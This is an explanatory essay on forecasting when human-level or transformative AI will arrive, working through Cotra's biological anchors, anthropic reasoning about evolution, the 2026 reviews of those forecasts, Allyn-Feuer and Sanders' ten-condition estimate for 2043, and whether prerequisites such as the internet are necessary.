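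The amount of computation is also less clearly bounded than it looks. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the evolution figure assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. If neurons have existed for 600 million years, or 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, each animal would have to perform about 5,000 FLOP a second to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP. That total covers only the brains. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate enough of the animals' environment to tell which ones would survive. But engineers can search far more intelligently than random mutation does.

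The claim that engineers can match nature with a comparable amount of computation is the most doubtful of the four, and most criticism of Cotra's forecast concerns it.

### The luck of having evolved

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined another problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, whether intelligence appears on most suitable planets or on one in a trillion.

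Suppose intelligent life appears either on half of all planets or on one in a billion. A visitor who picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have strong evidence for the first possibility, because the discovery is 500 million times as likely if it is true. The planet's inhabitants would find intelligent life there in either case, so finding it gives them no evidence for either possibility. If the true rate is one in a billion, 10⁴¹ FLOP is the compute used by one extremely lucky run of evolution. Someone repeating evolution without that luck should expect to need a billion runs, or 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

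Some philosophers think that the inhabitants learn something. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers it implies, which restores the factor of 500 million. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who exist, and the factor disappears. Philosophers haven't resolved the dispute, so evidence that doesn't depend on it is useful.

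One source of such evidence is intelligence outside the human line of descent. Octopuses solve problems and learn well, yet their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Observers were bound to find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they could easily have found that octopuses didn't. So evolving something like an octopus from simple neurons probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. Octopuses provide no evidence about the step from there to human language and science, which happened only once.

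The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Suppose evolution needed several steps, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would tend to be spread evenly over the habitable period, with a similar gap left at the end. Earth has had life for roughly four billion years and may stay habitable for another billion, which suggests gaps of about a billion years and perhaps four improbable steps. Only about one of these would fall in the time since the first neurons. Most would be steps that engineers don't have to repeat, such as the origin of life. But a single step could still have been improbable enough to add many orders of magnitude to the difficulty.

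The figure for one upbringing, 10²⁴ FLOP, mostly avoids this problem. Children reliably grow into intelligent adults, so the figure doesn't depend on luck. To rely on it, an engineer would still have to find a learning method as good as the one the genome provides.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", a single system whose copies would together count as transformative AI. This target differs from both HLMI and AGI. She first used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms.

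The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. According to Epoch AI, this adjustment and others raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. One of the others accounted for several systems that had already used about as much compute as the lowest estimates without being transformative.

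Three more anchors start from the brain's computing speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words.

She then estimated the model's size. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per input for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, so she thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settled on about 30. That implies 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

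The training cost follows from

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how the number of training examples grows with the size of a network. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A program learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback on every word, while one learning abilities that evolution developed over whole animal lifetimes might need years of experience for each example.

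She split the range into short, medium and long horizons. The middle of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours. One example then takes 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and her median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP implies about 10¹⁴ examples. If the number of examples stays the same, making the horizon a thousand times longer or shorter changes the total compute by the same factor.

The genome anchor also uses the speed of the brain, but with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. Its horizons are several years long, by analogy with evolution. The evolution anchor uses the total computation of all animal brains.

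| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ |
| Genome | network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ |
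| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Other accounts give somewhat different numbers. Epoch AI gives 10³² FLOP for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one. Since each horizon is a thousand times longer than the one before, the unrounded medians are probably near 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, and the two sources rounded them in opposite directions. Rounding can't explain the 10⁴⁵ FLOP that one later review gives for the evolution anchor.

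Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. She gave the three horizon anchors 65% in total, including 30% for the medium one, and kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. These weights are judgements, and they determine much of the shape of the result. If all six anchors had equal weights, the lifetime anchor would count for more than three times as much as it does in hers.

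### From computation to dates

Cotra projected three trends to estimate when developers could afford the training. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement would halve every two years and could fall by at most a factor of 1,000.

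At an assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is 7.9 orders of magnitude above that. Each year, spending grows by a factor of 1.41, FLOP per dollar by 1.32, and algorithmic efficiency by 1.41. Effective compute therefore grows 2.6-fold a year, or 0.42 orders of magnitude. If all three trends start in 2025, the gap closes after about 19 years, in 2044. The limits on spending and algorithms delay this by less than a year.

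Cotra repeated the calculation for the whole distribution of compute requirements. Epoch AI reports the result as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overestimated the chance of early arrival, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance of arrival by later dates, because researchers would probably find other routes.

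### How the assumptions held up

In 2023, Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy that extends Cotra's framework. Like her framework, it starts from an amount of compute that would have been enough to reach its target with the ideas of 2020, but the target is AGI, defined much as in Davidson's 2021 report. It also includes the effect of AI on AI research. As systems automate more of the work, algorithms and chips improve faster, so the next systems arrive sooner.

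The strength of this effect depends on the gap between an AI that can do some of the work and one that can do all of it. Davidson's central estimates were that AI would need two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to 20%, and another four to go from 20% to 100%. According to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected the second stretch, measured by the economic value of jobs, to take about three years.

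Alexander reviewed both forecasts in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By his account, Davidson's extension moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and both forecasters were fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation. Their main mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

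These figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's measurements to grade Davidson's model. Crox's own comparison shows a larger gap, with measured growth of about 12-fold a year against a forecast of 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 also give about 2.6-fold. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have mixed up two numbers. On any of these figures, the forecast growth was much too slow.

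The mistake about algorithms was in the part of the model on which Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no system can yet do. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress instead. ImageNet was an easy test on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, and measured algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

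Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an estimate by Epoch AI that compute requirements halve every eight months, an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of about threefold progress a year, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI measured the compute needed to train systems to a given performance, while Gundlach and colleagues inferred efficiency from falling prices. The two quantities could easily have changed at different rates.

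Still, algorithms don't account for the whole error. The medium-horizon example shows how much each correction matters, if the starting point stays at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and the limits on growth are removed:

| Growth assumed | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's inputs | 2.6-fold | 19 |
| Algorithms corrected to 3-fold | 5.6-fold | 10.5 |
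| Physical compute corrected to 3.6-fold | 5.1-fold | 11 |
| Both corrected | 10.8-fold | 7.6 |

Either correction alone moves the forecast about eight years earlier. But Crox expected growth in physical compute to slow around 2030, when training a new generation of systems would require data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The date in the last row is therefore probably too early for anyone who accepts the medium-horizon anchor.

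Alexander writes that Crox's recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers gives AGI in 2030, but omits a second change that Crox made. Epoch's growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Combined with Davidson's gap, this estimate implied that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶, which alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. The 2030 date is the average over faster and slower scenarios.

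Much of the shift therefore comes from making the target 5,000 times easier to reach, based on a percentage that Crox admits is hard to ground in data. The report card is good evidence that the old growth rates were wrong, but much weaker evidence for 2030. The old forecast's inputs turned out wrong, but its median date has not arrived yet. The claim that this median was about twenty years too late rests on a comparison with current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

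### Whether biology tells engineers anything

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors themselves, years before the growth figures were available. Alexander explained Yudkowsky's argument in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Planes don't flap their wings and cars don't have leg muscles, so the energy that birds and horses use is a poor guide to what planes and cars need. In the same way, the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to what a system that works differently would need. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant.

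*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of this criticism targets assumptions about how transformative AI will arrive that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. On this reading, training one enormous network is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if it would work by some date, cleverer routes can only bring that date forward.

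That is a reasonable defence of an upper limit, but it makes the median hard to interpret. If the anchors estimate how much computation a wasteful method needs, someone who expects researchers to find better methods should expect AI before the model's median date. Yudkowsky made this argument. He thought that if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster first. Alexander credits him with being right that 2050 was too late, although progress so far has come mostly from deep learning.

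Even Cotra's comparison with the brain may not measure how efficient algorithms were in 2020. She estimated that they were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports that the reader David Schneider-Joseph noticed she had based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Few of these had anything to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone making the same comparisons in 2000 would have got much the same answer for the algorithms of 2000.

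This causes a contradiction when the model adds algorithmic progress. If the compute requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls 256-fold in twenty years. A forecaster who put the requirement at 10³⁴ FLOP in 2000 would expect it to be about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2020. But the same method applied in 2020 would give 10³⁴ again. Alexander found this interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

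People also disagree about whether the new approach Yudkowsky expected has already arrived. Since 2024, developers have made systems much better by letting them compute for longer on each question (test-time compute). Alexander treats this as a bend in the trend, not a new paradigm. One critic of his review replied that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On that view, progress continued while the quantity Cotra tracked grew unusually slowly. A defender of Cotra's model answered that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

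A forecaster could count test-time compute as algorithmic progress, since it gets more out of the same training run. But if the term covers every improvement that doesn't come from training compute, no discovery could show that the framework was wrong.

Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind one training signal, while METR's is the length of a task that an AI system can complete. Alexander confused the two when he tested the anchors against METR's measurements. He concluded that the short horizons were ruled out, because systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and haven't become transformative. But a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word may still complete tasks that take hours. If anything, that supports the short-horizon anchor, since it suggests that long tasks don't require equally long training examples.

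His claim that the choice of anchor matters less than the growth rate is better supported. A thousandfold error about the difficulty shifts the date by three years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by seven years at Cotra's 2.6-fold. If growth stays fast, forecasters can disagree widely about the brain and still give similar dates.

### Single numbers inside a distribution

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue, meaning here that computation would keep getting cheaper. Alexander found this objection hard to understand, since the model makes many background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth.

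The medium-horizon example lends some support to Nostalgebraist's argument. Cheaper hardware provides only about 2.2 of the 7.9 orders of magnitude needed by 2044, and spending and algorithms each provide half of the rest. But if hardware prices stopped falling in 2025, spending could contribute only about 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2100 before reaching its limit, and algorithms could contribute 3, which together wouldn't close the gap. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one study of image classifiers.

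Cotra's model produces a probability distribution, but most of its spread comes from uncertainty about the compute requirement. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and algorithmic efficiency.

The earlier log-uniform example, which gave a 20% chance at the outset that more than 10⁴¹ FLOP are needed, shows the effect. It assigns about 5.5% to each further factor of ten in compute. If the forecaster is certain that effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the chance of success within ten years is 23%. If the forecaster moves 25% of their probability to 10.7-fold growth, which would make the chance 57%, the overall chance rises to 31% and the median wait falls from about 22 years to about 18. The forecast changes only because the forecaster is now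 uncertain about how fast effective compute grows, while their view of how hard AI is stays the same.

Replacing Cotra's single number with a distribution wouldn't have been enough if the distribution was too narrow. The two sets of studies she considered gave halving times between 13 and 36 months, or growth of 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. A curve fitted to those figures would have given little weight to the threefold growth that followed. To give it more weight, Cotra would have had to allow for the chance that the studies were measuring the wrong kind of task. She knew they might be, but she used that doubt only to lower the estimate, when it was also a reason to widen the range.

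Social pressure can also influence inputs set by hand. In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that opinion in Cotra's circles had more or less fixed her conclusion in advance, and that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander disagreed, saying she had little freedom because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. Cotra's report in fact names two, but neither would have given her anything near threefold growth.

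The reader pointed out that Cotra found several other ways to shorten her forecast in 2022, when she moved the median to 2040. So she could have reached a different answer, though this doesn't show that she chose hers to please anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project later recalled that he adjusted her spreadsheet to match his own views and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

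Both can be right. A forecaster using a model like this has to state each assumption, which is how Crox could find the wrong ones, but must still judge how much to trust them. Mistakes in the inputs also may not cancel out. Enthusiasm about AI attracts both money for larger training runs and researchers who improve the algorithms, so physical compute and algorithmic efficiency can exceed a forecast together. A forecaster who gave each input its own distribution but treated the inputs as independent would still underestimate the chance that growth is much faster or slower than expected.

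## What makes something a prerequisite

Strictly, a prerequisite for human-level AI is something without which nobody can reach that milestone by any route. People tend to use the word more loosely, to cover computation and the other things that go into building it. Computation alone would not be enough, so they also count algorithms that make good use of it, money for chips and electricity to run them.

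### Four kinds of claim

Electricity is a prerequisite for human-level AI because every kind of computer needs power. A prerequisite limits a forecast, because the chance of human-level AI by some date can't exceed the chance that everything it needs will exist by then. How much electricity limits the forecast depends on the amount that every route to human-level AI needs. A thousand new power stations aren't a prerequisite, because only some routes need that many.

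Silicon chips are necessary only on some routes to human-level AI, since a quantum or optical computer might do the same work. A shortage of silicon would therefore lower the chance of success only on the routes that use it. The same is true of any particular algorithm, since a different one might also work.

Investment mostly makes human-level AI arrive sooner. With a tenth of the money, researchers could buy their chips later, when they are cheaper, and try the same ideas over more years.

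Some people make the much stronger claim that enough compute would be sufficient for human-level AI, even with existing algorithms. If they are right, the chance of human-level AI is at least as high as the chance that someone builds a large enough computer. Cotra's model includes a claim of this kind about the algorithms of 2020.

These distinctions are less clear when a forecast has a deadline. Human-level AI could arrive eventually without heavy investment, but perhaps not by 2043. So there are more requirements for it to arrive by a given year than for it to arrive at all.

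### Combining the probabilities

On a single route every step has to succeed, so the forecaster multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the chance of a new algorithm is 50%, and the chance of enough chips to run it is 40% once it exists, the route has a 20% chance of succeeding.

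Only one route has to work, so the chances of different routes add up, with any overlap counted once. Suppose the first route has a 20% chance of success, and a second has a 10% chance if the first fails. The total is then 20% + 80% × 10% = 28%. If the same obstacles tend to block both routes, the second might have only a 5% chance when the first fails, making the total 24%.

Multiplying the wrong probabilities can cause a large error. Suppose that human-level AI requires five steps, and that AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step has a 90% chance of success if research is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each step on its own therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. The correct answer is ½ × (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), or 30%. Once one step has succeeded, research is probably easy, which raises the chance of success at the later steps, so the probabilities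 to multiply are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%.

### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions to estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to require deployment at scale by January 2043 and set the cost limit at $25 an hour.

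| Condition | Probability, given those above | Product so far | Final result if this one were certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 0.67% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 0.87% |
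| Regulation doesn't push it past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| A severe depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

The estimate for algorithms draws on problems that remained difficult after years of work. Driverless cars had taken far longer than their makers promised, AI had not replaced radiologists, and programmers still couldn't make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl or eat.

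The condition about learning exists because of the 2043 deadline. People take 20 to 30 years to master a complex job, mostly by learning from one experience after another. An AI chef that refines a soufflé after each attempt can't bake a hundred one after another any faster than a person. An AGI that appeared in 2038 and learned at human speed would therefore not master such a job by 2043. Developers might speed up learning with simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that pool their experience. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the same method to 2100, they dropped this condition.

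The last five probabilities already allow for disruptions that do little harm. For example, the paper assumes a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss the deadline, which leaves a 70% chance that it doesn't.

### Which conditions carry the result

The conditions on running cost, learning speed and production lower the estimate most. Their probabilities multiply to 2.9%, while those of the other seven multiply to 14%. Removing all five possible disruptions raises the final estimate only to 1.1%.

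| Change to the estimates | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Running cost and faster learning certain | 6.2% |
| Running cost, faster learning and production certain | 14% |
| Robots and production certain, running cost raised to 80% | 7.2% |
| Both software conditions certain and all disruptions removed | 4.4% |

The 16% for running cost combines a guess about how much computation AGI will need with a guess about how much more cost-effective chips will become. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second. Matching that with H100s, Nvidia's best AI chip in 2023, would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at $2.50 an hour per chip. They gave equal probability to ten possible requirements for AGI, from at most 10¹⁶ to at least 10²⁵ FLOP a second, and expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. About 16% of the combinations cost less than $25 an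 hour.

The 16% is sensitive to rounding. Because the calculation uses whole factors of ten, several combinations come out at exactly $25, and the paper counts them as failures. Together they have a probability of nearly 10%, so counting them as successes would raise the 16% to 25% and the final answer to 0.6%.

The brain estimate matters more. It is at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure of 10¹⁵. Part of the difference comes from an experiment in which other researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one neuron. The rest comes from assuming that a neuron computes about 100 times a second, whether or not it fires. But copying a neuron exactly may take far more computation than reproducing only its useful function. Reproducing one artificial unit exactly with living neurons would probably take many neurons too, but that wouldn't show that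 artificial units are more powerful than neurons.

If the ten possible requirements are centred on Cotra's figure instead, the chance of meeting the cost limit rises from 16% to 66%. The final answer rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, which is still low because nine other factors remain.

The paper's estimate for production conflicts with its own cost limit. The estimate averages over seven equally likely requirements, from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to over a billion. At 50 chips a wafer, 100 million wafers would yield five billion chips. Even if each chip were 100 times as powerful as an H100 for the same $2.50 an hour, running them all would cost about $110 trillion a year. The paper's target is a trillion hours of AI labour a year, so each hour would cost $110, which exceeds the $25 limit that is also meant to cover training. If AGI meets the limit,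 only the four smallest requirements are possible, and the paper's odds for those average 79%, compared with 46% for all seven. This correction raises the paper's final estimate to 0.7%.

### The 2023 assumptions in 2026

Spending on chips has grown much faster than the paper assumed. In early 2023 Nvidia earned about $16 billion a year from data centres. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a scenario they called aggressive, in which this revenue would grow 50% a year and reach $36 trillion in 2042. At that rate, it would have reached about $65 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026, equivalent to $356 billion a year. From there, growth of 50% a year would bring revenue to $36 trillion in late 2037. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices, so the number of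 wafers has probably grown less than revenue.

The paper also expressed doubt that a single company could raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for a speculative project. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of about $725 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That money also pays for ordinary cloud computing and isn't all going into one system. Still, investors are willing to commit sums of this size before anyone has built AGI.

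Data centre power is further below the paper's upper estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it might be extremely hard to concentrate 10 to 100 gigawatts around a handful of data centres. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the largest operating one at about 0.95 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the low end of that range.

The price of computation is a smaller source of error than the amount of computation an AI worker needs, which was uncertain by a factor of a billion. In the paper's forecast, cost-effectiveness improves by about 27% a year, or by a factor of 2.3 by mid-2026 and 38 over fifteen years. A somewhat different rate would add little to the overall uncertainty.

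Current systems provide some evidence about how much computing power AGI would need. The paper gave an 80% probability that it would need at least 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or a thousand H100s, for every human equivalent. AI companies now sell individual programmers access to systems that can complete tasks that would take a person hours, and they could hardly do so at current prices if each user needed a thousand chips. AGI that could do every job, not just programming, might need much more computing power than these systems. But someone making the estimate today should give more weight to lower requirements than the paper did.

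### Objections to the chain

Treating correlated steps as independent is the error in the easy-or-hard example. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this error and cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages and treated each as a coin toss, although a candidate who survived five would probably be strong enough to survive the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their own probabilities are conditional. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than they would otherwise expect. They also assume it would face more regulation and a higher risk of war, so some conditional probabilities are lower than the unconditional ones.

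This answers the objection in principle, but the production estimate shows that they didn't always apply it. Timing is another example. Their figures for war and other disruptions assume that AGI would arrive in the last few years before the deadline, when even a short delay would make it miss. They say that readers who expect it within five or ten years should lower those risk estimates substantially. Any evidence that algorithms or cheap computation will come early should therefore also raise the probabilities further down the list.

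A related problem is that many of the conditions can compensate for one another. Very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots, while weaker AI would need better ones. More efficient algorithms would need fewer chips. Five independent quantities have about a 50% chance of adding up to an above-average total, but only a 3% chance of all being above average. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this within the condition on running cost, where better software can make up for worse hardware, but not between most of the other conditions.

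The list may also omit entire routes to human-level AI. They answer that their steps are generic, and that the only technology they firmly assume is silicon. They put the chance that a rival technology will be ready at 0.3%, the product of a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up in time.

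The more important omission is a route on which AI first automates research, then helps to solve the problems of cost, learning and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider this unlikely because earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves without causing sudden growth. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. They agree that AI cheaper than people could speed up research enormously, but say that transformative AGI would already have arrived by then. That doesn't follow from their definition, because a system that could do chip research for less than a human wage but couldn't cook or nurse wouldn't count as transformative AGI.

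Even an unlikely alternative matters when the listed route has a chance of only 0.4%. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the list is wrong about what AGI requires, and that AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving by 2043 in that case. That possibility adds 3 percentage points to the forecast, more than seven times the paper's estimate. The final forecast then depends mostly on how much the reader trusts the list.

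People who avoid extreme confidence at each step of a long chain will get a low overall probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. An overall chance of 50% requires an average of about 93% per step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recommend avoiding extreme confidence, and they found it hard to go as high as 80% for algorithms or above 80% for war. This caution at each step produces a very confident forecast that the final outcome won't happen. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

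Their defence is that the same method gives 41% for 2100, so it can produce high numbers, at least when most of the steps are near 90%. This doesn't show that the estimates for 2043 are right. The paper also includes an example of how much framing matters. Someone who lists 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and treats them all as equally likely, gets 9%. Reversing the two counts gives 91%.

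Finally, several of the conditions are prerequisites only under some definitions of AGI. Robots are necessary only if AGI has to do physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, and removing the robot condition alone raises the estimate to 0.67%. If a capable system only has to exist, however expensive it is and without mass deployment, the conditions on running cost and production also drop out, and the estimate rises to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their target is far harder than AGI in general, and they tell readers to set any condition they consider unnecessary to 100%. Quoting their 0.4% as the chance of human-level AI by 2043 would therefore be misleading.

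### When a prerequisite arrives late

A true prerequisite also changes how to interpret past failures. If human-level AI was impossible until some technology existed, failure was certain in the years before it, so those years shouldn't count as failed trials when estimating how hard the problem has been since.

In Davidson's formula for the chance of success within *m* years, *m* ÷ (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*), *n* is the number of failed years, which a late start reduces. If some prerequisite, perhaps the internet, arrived in 1995, there would have been 31 relevant failures by 2026 instead of 70. Under Laplace's rule, this raises the chance of success in the next ten years from 10/81 to 10/42.

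| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1995 | Counting from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 24% | 91% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 11% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The last column shows the largest possible effect, for a prerequisite that arrived as late as 2026. With Davidson's central value of 1/300, discarding the earlier failures raises the forecast by just 0.6 percentage points, because they had hardly lowered it. The date of a prerequisite changes the forecast a great deal only if the starting estimate was optimistic.

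The table uses the same *f* for every starting date, which is debatable. By 1995 the field had almost forty years of ideas to draw on, so the chance of success in its first year with the prerequisite might have been higher than in 1956. If so, the later starting date would raise the forecast by more than the table shows.

All of this applies only if the technology was needed on every route. If it was needed on only one route, the earlier failures are still evidence against the others. If it only made research faster, the earlier years count as partial trials. A forecaster who is unsure can combine the possibilities, but should first adjust their weights by how likely each made the failures so far. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of failing every year is 1/71 if the count starts in 1956 and 1/32 if it starts in 1995. If the two starting dates began with equal weights, 1995 now gets 69%, and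 the combined forecast for the next ten years is 20%.

A prerequisite that is still missing lowers the forecast. If it will certainly arrive in 2031, success is possible in only five of the ten years to 2036. With *f* at 1/300, the forecast is then 5/304, or 1.6%, instead of 2.6%.

By the same reasoning, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have probably counted one obstacle twice, to some extent, in their 2043 forecast. They lower the probability for algorithms because of the failures with driverless cars and radiology, then lower the total again because computation is too expensive. But if AGI needs anything like the 10²⁰ FLOP a second that they attribute to the brain, no past project had enough computation to succeed. The failures would then be weak evidence that algorithms are missing, because good algorithms might have failed on such small computers too.

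## Whether a global communication network is necessary

The internet may be a prerequisite for human-level AI. Researchers had been trying to build such AI for decades before most people could go online, and today's most capable systems learned largely from text posted online. But developers may have needed only the text, and the internet may just have been the cheapest source of it.

People who call the internet necessary could have any of four roles in mind:

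- It provides the data on which developers train their systems.
- It lets researchers share ideas, and lets the companies that design and make chips work together.
- It brings finished systems to users, and the users' feedback to developers.
- It is itself the thing that becomes intelligent.

### A network that wakes up

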